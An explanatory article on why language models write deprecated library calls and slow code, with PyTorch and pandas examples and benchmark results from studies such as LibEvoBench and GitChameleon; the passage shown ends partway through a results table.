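# Outdated API calls and slow code from language models: causes, detection and remedies

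## What are outdated API calls and performance regressions?

Outdated API calls and performance regressions are two software faults that ordinary tests can miss. An outdated API call uses part of a software library in a way that was correct for an earlier version but is discouraged, changed or no longer supported in the version in use. A performance regression is a change that makes a program measurably slower or makes it use more memory or other resources. Both human programmers and language models produce these faults. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found outdated calls in the output of all seven models tested, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama. The problem persists in much newer models. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were less accurate on APIs that had changed between versions than on APIs that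 had not.

### Libraries, versions and deprecation

A library is ready-made code for other programs to use. For example, PyTorch lets Python programs do the mathematics of deep learning, and pandas lets them work with tables of data. A program uses a library through the library's application programming interface (API), which consists of the functions, classes and parameters that the maintainers offer for outside use. Programmers also call a single one of these functions or classes an API.

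Maintainers publish a library in numbered versions, fixing bugs, adding functions, and renaming or rearranging existing ones as they go. A breaking change makes code that used to work fail or give a different result. The release notes for PyTorch 1.13 contain examples of both. Before that version, a program that tried to store 1000 as an 8-bit integer, which can hold nothing above 127, got −24 without any warning. Version 1.13 stops with an error instead. It also corrected `torch.floor_divide`, which had been rounding towards zero instead of down. The same call to divide −3 by 2 now gives −2 instead of −1, and no error alerts the user to the change.

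Developers protect their projects from such surprises with version pins. A version pin is a line in a project's dependency file that fixes a library to one version, such as `pandas==1.1.5` in a Python project's `requirements.txt`. Cipollone and colleagues note that large production codebases often pin hundreds of libraries and rarely upgrade them, because every upgrade means checking and perhaps rewriting the code that depends on the library. Whether a call is correct therefore depends on which version the project has installed.

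A deprecated API still works, but its maintainers advise against using it and may remove it later. This gives users time to adapt, and the maintainers typically add a warning that names the replacement. A removed API no longer exists in the installed version, so a program that calls it fails. Many users never act on the warning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research by McDonnell and colleagues in which developers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated uses.

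PyTorch has twice deprecated and then removed a name for its least-squares function. Given matrices A and B, the function finds the matrix X that brings the product AX as close as possible to B. In version 1.2, of August 2019, the maintainers renamed it from `torch.gels` to `torch.lstsq`, and with PyTorch's *Rename gels to lstsq (#23460)* they kept the old name as an alias that printed a deprecation warning. They dropped the alias in the next version, according to PyTorch's *pypi torch 1.3.0*. In version 1.9, of June 2021, they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. According to PyTorch's *Deprecate torch.lstsq (#57743)*, this change did not remove the function and only warned once when a program called it. The maintainers removed `torch.lstsq` in version 1.13, in October 2022.

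| PyTorch version | `torch.gels` | `torch.lstsq` | `torch.linalg.lstsq` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and earlier | works | does not exist yet | does not exist yet |
| 1.2 | deprecated | works | does not exist yet |
| 1.3 to 1.8 | removed | works | does not exist yet |
| 1.9 to 1.12 | removed | deprecated | works |
| 1.13 and later | removed | removed | works |

So `torch.lstsq` was the recommended name for less than two years. A 2020 tutorial that teaches it was correct when written, but its code fails today. Code can also call a function that is too new for the installed library. In the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.lstsq didn't work*, a user asks why Python reports that `torch` has no attribute `lstsq`, and the answer is that the user's installation predates version 1.2, which introduced the function. Cipollone and colleagues use "anachronistic" for both kinds of error, in which the call belongs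 to a different version of the library from the one in use.

Changing the function name is not always enough to fix an outdated call. PyTorch's reference page for the old function, *torch.lstsq*, warns that the replacement takes its arguments in reverse order and returns different things. The old call was `torch.lstsq(B, A)`, and the new one is `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`. If a programmer or a model changes only the name, the new function still accepts the matrices, because both have the same number of rows, but it solves the wrong problem by looking for the X that brings BX close to A. Code that unpacks the old function's two results will crash, because the new function returns four. Code that reads only the `solution` field, which exists in both versions, will keep running with a wrong answer.

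### How a language model writes code

Training on a very large collection of text and code adjusts a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. To write code, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step in this process checks the library, so whether the token after `torch.` begins `lstsq` or `linalg` depends on the patterns learned in training and on the prompt.

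A model's parametric knowledge is what it has stored in its weights, as opposed to what it reads in its prompt. This knowledge has a cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The pandas maintainers released version 3.0.0 on 21 January 2026, and their *What's new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)* warns that the new default type for text columns can break existing code. A model with a cutoff in mid-2025 can have learned almost nothing about what the final release contained. A later cutoff would not solve the problem, because the training data also holds years of code for older versions. According to Cipollone and colleagues, training compresses all of it into one set of weights, with no explicit mechanism for keeping the versions apart.

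How much this matters depends partly on the tool around the model. A completion tool suggests the next few tokens or lines as a programmer types, based mainly on the existing code. It does not run anything, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. A coding agent is a language model that works over many steps, reading files, editing the project, running commands and reading their output. An agent can check the version pin in `requirements.txt`, look up the documentation, or run the code and respond to the error when a call to a removed function fails.

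That helps agents avoid outdated calls, but only partly. Cipollone and colleagues point out that even inside an agent, a model can write hundreds of API calls in a single pass, and it looks something up only when it detects that it is missing information. Old calls that still work and slow code that returns the right answer produce no failure for the agent to react to.

### Slower than what?

"Slow" means little without a comparison, and studies of generated code use two different ones, often under the same name.

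A "performance regression" ordinarily means that software has become slower than its previous version. Someone times a task before and after a change, and if the task takes longer afterwards, the change caused a regression. For instance, the bug-fix release PyTorch 1.12.1 lists a "25% Performance regression" between two versions of one component, in the calculation of Hessians (matrices of second derivatives). When a coding agent edits a working project, this comparison is possible because the old code can still be run.

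When a model writes a program from scratch, there is no earlier version to compare it with. Researchers then usually compare the program with a reference solution, code that a person wrote for the same task. Some studies also use the word "regression" for generated code that runs slower than the reference solution, although the code has not become slower over time.

Comparing a model's code with the previous version can give the opposite result from comparing it with a reference solution. Suppose a function takes 10 seconds, an expert's rewrite, which serves as the reference solution, takes 2, and a model's rewrite takes 6. The model's code takes 40% less time than the previous version but three times as long as the reference solution. The reverse can happen when a bug fix adds a necessary check, since the fixed code may be slower than before but as fast as the best human fix. A figure for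 how often models "slow code down" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline, even if the timings are reliable.

### One loop with both faults

The pandas method `DataFrame.append` shows how an outdated call and slow code can meet in a single line. A DataFrame is pandas' table, and `append` adds rows to the end of it. The function below uses it to build a table from a list of readings, one row at a time:

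```python
def build_table(readings):
    table = pd.DataFrame(columns=["reading"])
    for value in readings:
        table = table.append({"reading": value}, ignore_index=True)
    return table
```

The code looks natural because Python lists also have an `append` method. A list's `append` adds an item to the existing list, but a DataFrame's `append` builds a new table and leaves the old one unchanged. The developer who proposed the deprecation on the pandas issue tracker called the analogy a poor one because pandas has to copy the existing data to create each result. In the same proposal, the developer noted that the method's page was around the tenth most visited in the library's API documentation.

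The maintainers deprecated the method in version 1.4.0 and told users to call `pandas.concat` instead, according to pandas' *What's new in 1.4.0 (January 22, 2022)*. pandas' *What's new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)* lists its removal. From that version on, the function above stops with an `AttributeError`, which Built In's *How to Fix AttributeError* covers.

The method's cost comes from the repeated copying. The first `append` copies no existing rows, the next copies one, the one after that copies two, and so on. For n rows the total is

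0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2.

With 10,000 readings that makes 49,995,000 copies of existing rows, or about 50 million. The alternative is to collect the rows first and join them once:

```python
def build_table(readings):
    rows = [pd.DataFrame({"reading": [value]}) for value in readings]
    return pd.concat(rows, ignore_index=True)
```

This version copies each row once, when it joins them, for 10,000 copies in all. The pandas documentation for `append` shows a similar pair of programs, labeled "less efficient" and "more efficient".

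The number of row copies doesn't translate directly into running time, because every call to pandas also has a fixed overhead. In a narrow table, that overhead may outweigh the copying until there are many rows. The joined version still makes 10,000 one-row tables, which passing a plain list of values to `pd.DataFrame` avoids. The loop is dangerous because doubling the number of rows quadruples the copying, so 100,000 readings require about 5 billion row copies.

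If an agent replaced a project's single `concat` call with the loop, the change would cause a performance regression once the table was large enough. A loop that a model wrote for a new program would have no earlier version to compare with, so it could only be called slower than a reference solution.

Now suppose the project has a functional test, which is a test that runs the code on a chosen input and checks the output:

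```python
def test_build_table():
    table = build_table(range(10))
    assert list(table["reading"]) == list(range(10))
```

The loop passes the test under pandas 1.3, where the method is not yet deprecated and the ten values come out in the right order. It also passes under 1.4 and 1.5, but with a `FutureWarning` in the log, which test runners do not normally count as a failure. It fails only under 2.0 or later, so the failure will not appear in a project pinned to an older version until someone upgrades pandas.

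The slowness doesn't show up under any version. For ten readings, the loop copies 45 existing rows and the single `concat` copies 10, a difference no one would notice in a test that finishes in a fraction of a second. The test checks only whether the output matches the expected values, which it does.

A repair can also remove one fault and leave the other. When pandas 2.0 broke parts of the charting library Plotly, alexcjohnson (2023), in *Px pandas2*, replaced `append` with `concat` and checked that the charts came out identical under pandas 1.1.5 and 2.0.1. This is a sound way to test whether a replacement behaves the same across versions. But if someone repairs the loop above by writing `table = pd.concat([table, new_row])` inside it, the code will run under both old and new versions and still copy the growing table at every step. According to pandas' older guide *Merge, join, and concatenate*,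 `concat` makes a full copy of the data, just as `append` did. Conversely, a single `append` that joins two large tables is outdated but about as fast as the `concat` that should replace it.

So each fault needs its own detector. A tool that looks for the outdated call must compare the code with the library's history and with the version the project uses now or plans to move to. To find the slow loop, someone has to run it on far more than ten rows and time it against another version of the code.

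## Why do models write deprecated API calls?

Language models write deprecated API calls mainly because they learned from public code that contains them. The code around the cursor often makes the old call more likely than its replacement, and the prompt normally doesn't mark the old call as deprecated. Most of the evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who first posted their study in 2024 and tested models that are now several generations old. Later studies support much of this explanation, but few have tested the role of training data directly.

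### How an old call gets into new code

When a library's maintainers deprecate a function, the programs that already call it stay online. Wang and colleagues searched open-source Python projects for 145 pairs of deprecated and replacement APIs. They found 9,022 functions that called a deprecated API and 19,103 that called a replacement, so 32% of these functions were outdated.

Even a recent collection of training data can consist largely of old material. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) examined the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. Over 80% of them were versions from before 2023, largely because web crawls pick up old copies. The RedPajama 7B model, trained on this collection, was best at predicting article versions from around mid-2019. This evidence comes from Wikipedia, but public code accumulates in a similar way.

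Training data mixes code for different library versions, usually without dates, so a model can write either the old call or the new one at the same point in a program. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote five completions of a function that checks whether an object is close enough to its goal. One used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement, `torch.linalg.norm`, and three used other functions, such as `torch.abs`.

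The surrounding code affects which call a model writes. If certain variable names and neighbouring calls often appeared with the old API in the training data, the model is more likely to use the old API when they appear again. The deprecation warning can't prevent this, because it appears only when someone runs the code.

A model can also write an old call because its training data ended before the replacement existed. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from cases where the data contained both versions.

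### Measuring the deprecated usage rate

To build their test, Wang and colleagues read the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries: NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn, SciPy, seaborn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers. They covered versions released since January 2019 and listed 247 pairs of deprecated and replacement APIs. They kept the 145 pairs for which they found both outdated and current functions in public code.

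The researchers turned each of the 28,125 functions into a prompt by removing the line that called either API and everything after it, then asked the model to continue. For example, one function checks that the installed PyTorch is version 1.9 or later, converts its inputs, and calls `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The prompt contained the check and the conversion, and the model had to write the next line. The prompts did not include the project's version pins.

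Each model wrote one completion per prompt, always taking the most probable next token. A program then identified the API in the completion, allowing for aliases such as `pd` for pandas. Let N be the number of prompts, D the number of completions that called the deprecated API, and R the number that called its replacement. The study's two measures are:

API usage plausibility = (D + R) / N

Deprecated usage rate = D / (D + R)

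"Plausible" means only that the completion called one of the two APIs in the pair. The researchers did not run the code, so a plausible completion could still be wrong. A completion that called a third API could also be a good solution, but it counts as neither deprecated nor current.

### What the models wrote

The table gives the results for all seven models. "Outdated" and "current" refer to the function each prompt came from. The last column, recalculated from the published percentages, shows what the overall rate would be with equal numbers of outdated and current prompts.

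| Model | Plausible, outdated | Plausible, current | Deprecated usage rate, outdated | Deprecated usage rate, current | Overall rate | Overall rate, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 7.9% | 12.4% | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% | 36% |
| CodeGen 2B | 15.9% | 20.1% | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% | 46% |
| CodeGen 6B | 20.7% | 23.6% | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 9.2% | 11.8% | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 37% |
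| StarCoder2 3B | 8.1% | 9.9% | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% | 45% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.9% | 13.8% | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% | 49% |

Overall, models used deprecated APIs in about 25% to 37% of plausible completions. The rate was 70% to 90% when the surrounding code was outdated, and still 9% to 18% when it was current.

The figure that other papers quote most is GPT-3.5's 37.4%. It combines two very different results:

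- Outdated prompts: 11.9% of 9,022 gives about 1,074 plausible completions, of which 85.7%, or 920, used the deprecated API.
- Current prompts: 13.8% of 19,103 gives about 2,636 plausible completions, of which 17.8%, or 469, used the deprecated API.

Together that makes 1,389 deprecated calls in 3,710 plausible completions, or 37.4%. But the sample contained more than twice as many current prompts as outdated ones. With equal numbers, exactly the same behaviour gives

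(0.119 × 0.857 + 0.138 × 0.178) / (0.119 + 0.138) ≈ 49%.

GPT-3.5's rate of 37.4% would therefore change with the code it was used on. A developer maintaining an old project would have seen a rate closer to 86%, and one working in up-to-date code closer to 18%.

The figure is the share of GPT-3.5's plausible completions that used deprecated calls, and plausible completions made up only 13% of the total. Lin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both miscite it as the deprecated share of all the model's API calls. Deprecated calls made up 4.9% of all 28,125 completions. In current code, the share was 2.5%.

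Wang and colleagues also report that larger models generally had higher deprecated usage rates. The three CodeGen models are the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. From the smallest to the largest, the overall rate rose from 24.9% to 34.2%. In current code it rose only from 9.0% to 11.1%, so most of the increase came from the larger models using the old API more often in outdated code.

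### The influence of the surrounding code

In about 70% to 90% of plausible completions, the model wrote the same API as the function's original author. To see whether this pattern also held in the underlying probabilities, Wang and colleagues took the six models whose weights are public and calculated how likely each API name was after each prompt. For a name made up of tokens t₁ to tₖ, they added the logarithms of the token probabilities:

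log P(name | prompt) = Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

In all six models, the deprecated names were significantly more likely after outdated code, and the replacements were significantly more likely after current code. The calculation favours short names such as `torch.lstsq` over longer ones such as `torch.linalg.lstsq`, because every extra token lowers the total. But that bias is unlikely to explain the result, because the preference reversed with the type of code.

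The researchers then compared the two types of code. For each pair of APIs, they collected the names of variables and called functions from the outdated functions and from the current ones. They divided the number of names found in both sets by the number found in either. The average was 0.266, meaning that about a quarter of the names appeared in both sets.

This fits the idea that old-looking code leads to old calls, but it doesn't prove it. The study gives no baseline for how much two random groups of functions that call the same API would overlap. The researchers also didn't change one clue at a time, such as a variable name, to see whether the model's choice changed. Memorization could also explain the result, because the functions came from public repositories and a model may have seen some of them in training and reproduced the original line.

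### Why some libraries are worse than others

The deprecated usage rate also varied widely between libraries. In the table below, "overlap" is the same measure of shared names, calculated for each library as a whole, and the last column gives the approximate range across the seven models.

| Library | Prompts | Share from outdated functions | Overlap | Deprecated usage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
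| NumPy | 3,555 | 16% | 0.056 | under 20% |
| scikit-learn | 2,182 | 45% | 0.060 | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 6,321 | 24% | 0.078 | under 25% |
| SciPy | 1,703 | 14% | 0.094 | 30–50% |
| seaborn | 2,233 | 40% | 0.054 | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 11,132 | 42% | 0.126 | 50–70% |
| pandas | 138 | 50% | 0.193 | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 163 | 61% | 0.672 | 40–100% |

(The published counts for the libraries add up to 27,427, about 700 short of the study's total.)

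Wang and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the way each library changed. When maintainers redesign a feature, the code around the call usually changes too, which gives the model a clue about which version to use. When they only move a function to another module, the surrounding code can stay the same. For example, SciPy's `comb`, which counts combinations, moved from `scipy.misc` to `scipy.special`. Code that computes the number of items and the number to choose could continue with either call, so the model's choice depends on how often each one appeared in its training data.

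The researchers give the example of the move from `torch.lstsq` to `torch.linalg.lstsq`. This changed the arguments and return values, although the researchers describe the parameters and usage as unchanged. The example still illustrates the difficulty, because the model sees only the lines before the call, and these can be identical for both versions. The differences appear in the call itself and the lines after it.

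The rates tend to rise with the overlap, but the relationship is loose. Seaborn has the lowest overlap but a rate of up to 60%. The figures for pandas and Transformers rest on fewer than 170 prompts each, and many of the models probably gave no plausible completion for most of those, so the wide ranges may be partly noise. The mix of prompts also affects the rates. Outdated functions supplied 42% of the PyTorch prompts but only 16% of the NumPy ones, which would push PyTorch's rate up even if the two libraries were equally difficult. The mix can't be the whole explanation, because scikit-learn had a larger share of prompts from outdated functions than PyTorch and a much lower rate.

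### Is the training data really the cause?

Wang and colleagues used code from public repositories as a stand-in for the models' training data, which the developers of CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 have not published. In that code, 32% of the functions were outdated, which looks close to the models' overall rates of 25% to 37%. But this is weak evidence about the effect of training data, because the same functions supplied the prompts and the models mostly repeated the original author's choice. A sample with more outdated functions would therefore have raised both numbers.

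A better test is to change the training data and measure the effect on the model. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) did this with general web pages, training 3-billion-parameter models month by month on crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. Some models trained only on each month's new pages, while others also trained on older ones again. The paper then measured how well each model predicted the official NumPy and PyTorch documentation, using perplexity, which is lower when the prediction is better.

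Training on older pages helped with NumPy and hurt with PyTorch. The model that saw only new pages had about 7% higher perplexity on NumPy documentation from its own period than a model trained on all the months at once. Giving every past month equal weight cut that gap to about 4%. For PyTorch, the same change widened the gap from roughly zero to about 13%. The age of the training data therefore affects what a model learns about a library. However, Li and colleagues attribute the PyTorch result to pages from before the library's release, which contain no PyTorch calls, old or new. They also did not ask the models to write code.

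*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and several open models, including StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder, on calls to cloud services. The models wrote valid calls much more often for common APIs than for rare ones. If the same holds for competing versions of one API, models would be more likely to write an old call with years of examples than its recent replacement.

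Liu and colleagues compared the dates when APIs were deprecated with the training cutoffs of the models they tested. Every deprecated API they recorded in the output of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B had been deprecated before the model's cutoff in February 2024. An early cutoff therefore can't explain those calls, but a mixture of old and new code in the training data can.

Liu and colleagues also trained models to stop producing deprecated calls. After this training, StarCoder2 3B still used APIs deprecated after the cutoff in 16.0% of completions, against 3.5% for those deprecated earlier. For DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the figures were 12.2% and 1.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a deprecation came before the cutoff, the training data already contained some code that used the replacement. This fits the training-data explanation, but only three APIs for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder were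 deprecated after the cutoff, so a few unusual functions could have produced the difference.

### Evidence from newer models

Two later studies reused the 145 pairs with a larger set of 65,596 prompts, all from functions that call the current API. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, CodeGemma 2B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, with each model choosing the most probable token at each step. For each model, more than 900 prompts, or at least 1.4%, produced the deprecated API in all three attempts. That is close to the earlier result for an instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which wrote the deprecated API for 1.4% of all prompts from functions that call the current API.

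Liu and colleagues instead drew five random completions per prompt and counted the prompts where the deprecated API appeared at least once. This happened for 9.2% of prompts with Qwen2.5-Coder, 7.8% with DeepSeek-Coder and 6.4% with StarCoder2. The problem was concentrated in certain APIs, since only 81 of the 145 pairs produced any deprecated calls.

These percentages are calculated over all prompts, so they are not deprecated usage rates, which are calculated over plausible completions. They show that the behaviour persists in current code, but only for small models with training data that ends in early 2024 or before.

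The closest evidence for much newer models comes from Cipollone and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and eleven others. The models rarely wrote the name of an API that was missing from the requested version. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 1.1% of the tests that asked for a call to a changing API in PyTorch, NumPy or SciPy. But this low figure doesn't show that GPT-5.5 avoids deprecated calls, because the test treats a deprecated function as existing for as long as it remains in the documentation. Writing `torch.lstsq` for PyTorch 1.9, for example, would count as choosing the wrong API, not as using one from the wrong version.

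In the same tests, adding the library's version number to the prompt did not measurably improve accuracy in any of the model families. The number should have helped if the models had linked each call to the versions in which it is correct, so this result fits the idea that models learn old and new calls without dates.

All of these results are for Python. *RustEvo^2* (2025) introduces a benchmark for Rust and argues that the language needs separate tests because its versioning and patterns of API change are different.

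## How well do current models know library versions?

Writing code for a stated library version is harder than avoiding deprecated calls. A model that always chose the newest API would never write a deprecated call, but its code would fail in any project pinned to a release older than that API. For example, *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that needs the logarithm of the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function under PyTorch 1.9. PyTorch didn't add the obvious choice, `torch.special.log_ndtr`, until version 1.11, so a correct solution has to use another library, such as SciPy.

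Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 dependency files from public GitHub projects. The pinned versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy covered nearly the whole release history of each library, and many were several years old.

The best models tested so far get most individual calls right. On LibEvoBench, a benchmark by Cipollone and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 out of 100 on unchanged APIs and 86.4 on changed ones. Scores are much lower on benchmarks that run complete functions, but those scores are mostly for older models.

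### How LibEvoBench works

LibEvoBench covers ten versions of PyTorch, ten of NumPy and nine of SciPy, chosen because many projects pin them. Its 124,426 items belong to three tasks:

- **API Calling** (29,667 items): The model fills in a missing call in real code from a project with a known version pin. In one item, a training script prints "Compiling model ..." and continues with `model = torch.`, and the answer is `torch.compile`.
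- **API Identification** (39,665 items): The model reads a version number, a module and a description, and names the API. For `scipy.fft` and "Compute the inverse fast Hankel transform", the answer is `ifht`.
- **Signature Recall** (55,094 items): The model reads an API's name and a version number, and writes the signature, which lists the parameters that the API accepts.

API Calling comes with four levels of prompt:

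| Level | What the prompt contains | What the benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | the code around the gap | API name |
| L1 | the code and a description of the wanted API, without its name | API name |
| L2 | the same as L1, plus the library version | API name |
| L3 | the code, the API's name and the version, without a description | parameters |

A name must match exactly. For parameters, L3 measures recall, the share of expected parameters that the model supplied. Signature Recall uses the F1 score, which also penalises unexpected parameters.

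Cipollone and colleagues tested thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, they had the models answer in a single step, without tools or extended reasoning, to measure the knowledge stored in the models' weights.

### Compatibility matrices and types of error

The benchmark grades answers using a compatibility matrix with a row for each API and a column for each version. A 1 means the API exists in that version, a 0 means it doesn't, and NA means the evidence conflicts. A second matrix records the same information for each signature.

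The evidence comes from the official documentation index and from a program that searches an installed copy of the library. An API counts as present only if both sources contain it, because either can be wrong. For example, `torch.Size` was public from PyTorch's earliest releases but missing from the documentation until version 2.4. Only 3.4% of the cells are NA.

The matrices also divide the APIs into two groups. Stable APIs have the same signature in every version covered. Changing APIs, which the paper calls "evolving", appear, disappear or get a new signature between versions. They make up 33% to 71% of the APIs, depending on the library.

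With the matrix, a program can sort every answer into one of four classes. Suppose a project pins PyTorch 1.8 and the right call is `torch.lstsq`:

| Class | Example answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | `torch.lstsq` | the expected API |
| Invalid | `torch.inverse` | exists in 1.8, but is not the expected API |
| Anachronistic | `torch.linalg.lstsq` | exists only from 1.9 |
| Unknown | `torch.least_squares` | exists in none of the versions |

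"Invalid" is a slightly misleading name, since such a call may run and may even be a reasonable alternative.

### The SEUS formula

Cipollone and colleagues combine the results into a Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS). For each version, let S be the score on stable APIs and E the score on changing ones. The first step takes their harmonic mean:

B = 2SE / (S + E)

The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and it falls further below it as the two scores move apart. A model therefore can't make up for poor results on changing APIs with excellent ones on stable APIs. The formula then subtracts two penalties:

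SEUS = average of [mean(B) − 0.5 × SD(E) − 0.5 × A]

SD(E) is the standard deviation of the changing-API score across versions, and A is the percentage of anachronistic answers on changing APIs. The mean is also taken over versions, and the outer average is taken over combinations of library and task.

GPT-5.4 has the highest score. Its averages of 92.0 and 86.4 give

2 × 92.0 × 86.4 / (92.0 + 86.4) ≈ 89.1.

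The published penalties, 2.0 for variation and 1.0 for anachronistic answers, already include the factor of 0.5. Subtracting them gives 89.1 − 2.0 − 1.0 = 86.1. The published score is slightly lower, at 86.0, because the benchmark calculates B for each version and task before averaging, instead of starting from the overall averages.

| Model | Stable | Changing | Variation penalty | Anachronism penalty | SEUS |
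|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 52.6 |

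The choice of 0.5 for both penalties hardly matters. The researchers tried 25 combinations of weights, and the ranking stayed almost the same.

Cipollone and colleagues call the gap between models' scores on stable and changing APIs structural, because it appears in all four model families and doesn't shrink with size among the Qwen models. But the gap has shrunk quickly between generations. GPT-5.1 scored 12.2 points lower on changing APIs than on stable ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 5.6 points lower. The newest model tested was GPT-5.5, from April 2026, so the results don't cover later models.

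### Newer releases are harder

Scores on stable APIs stayed nearly flat from the oldest release to the newest, while scores on changing APIs fell. Reasoning didn't stop this. The researchers repeated the PyTorch tests with three models and extended reasoning, and measured the gap between stable and changing APIs in points:

| Model | Oldest release, no reasoning | Newest release, no reasoning | Oldest release, with reasoning | Newest release, with reasoning |
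|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 | 24.8 | 5.2 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 10.9 |

Reasoning raised the scores and slightly narrowed the gap at every release, but the gap still grew from release to release by about as much as it did without reasoning. This makes sense if the models are missing a fact, such as a parameter's new name, that they can't work out by reasoning for longer.

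Knowledge cutoffs explain only part of the decline. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every release in the benchmark, yet they still did worse on changing APIs in newer releases than in older ones. Among models with earlier cutoffs, scores on changing APIs fell by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how much code for each version existed when the model was trained.

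That explanation also complicates the comparison between the two groups. Stable APIs have existed in every version covered, so programmers have had years to publish examples of them. The changing group includes functions that were new in the latest release. Models may do worse on this group partly because those functions are rare, rather than because the models confuse versions.

The errors point to both problems. When models had to name a changing API, they rarely chose one from another version, as the previous section described. Confusion between versions was more common in the parameters. In Signature Recall, 6.3% of the parameters that GPT-5.5 wrote for changed PyTorch APIs belonged to a different version of the same API. GPT-5.5's full results, with stable APIs first and changing ones second, show the same pattern:

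| Task | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| API Calling, L1 | 90.4 / 89.0 | 88.0 / 83.6 | 95.4 / 90.1 |
| API Identification | 92.3 / 84.3 | 92.2 / 87.2 | 89.3 / 87.7 |
| Signature Recall | 95.7 / 86.1 | 92.5 / 88.4 | 99.0 / 80.1 |

In real PyTorch code, GPT-5.5 chose APIs that change between versions almost as accurately as stable ones, and the 1.4-point difference is within the margin of error. Its largest gap between the two kinds, almost 19 points, was in recalling SciPy signatures. A developer using this model should therefore check a call's arguments at least as carefully as its name.

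### What helps the model choose

Stating the library version made little difference. In the PyTorch tests without reasoning, moving from L1 to L2 raised accuracy on changing APIs by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, and lowered it by 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With reasoning, the gains were 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points, respectively.

Cipollone and colleagues describe the models as "version-oblivious", but the version number could rarely help in this test. By L2 the model already has a description of the API it needs, and only a small share of its wrong answers come from another version. A fairer test would use only cases where the right answer depends on the version.

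Adding the description at L1 had a much larger effect, raising accuracy by 10 to 20 points. This doesn't show that documentation fixes outdated calls, because the description also includes what the programmer wants to do. At L0, the model has only the surrounding code from which to predict what follows `model = torch.`. The descriptions also omit the parameter list and version information, the parts of the documentation most useful for correcting an outdated call. A later section covers experiments with full documentation.

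The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch items, all of which stated the version, but the model never used it. The prompt told the model to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged searching, so the result may not apply to a coding agent told to check its work.

### Benchmarks that run the code

LibEvoBench compares names and parameters without running any code. GitChameleon 2.0 requires a solution to pass tests in an environment with the stated version installed. Misra and colleagues wrote its 328 Python problems by hand, using documented changes in 26 libraries. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen code for them in training. RustEvo², the 2025 Rust benchmark, is among those that instead test whether models can adapt to versions newer than their training data.

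Each GitChameleon problem has a visible test, which a system can use to improve its answer, and hidden tests, which determine the score. With one attempt and no help, the leading models of early 2025 solved about half of the problems. OpenAI's o1 solved 51.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.0%, GPT-4o 49.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.8% and GPT-4.1 48.5%. Misra and colleagues later added DeepSeek-V3.2, at 43.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash, which has the highest published score at 55.2%. The standard error is about 2.8 points, so even Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance.

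Outside help made a larger difference than the choice among these models:

| Model | One attempt | With retrieved documentation | After feedback from the visible test | In a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% | 55.5% (Goose) |
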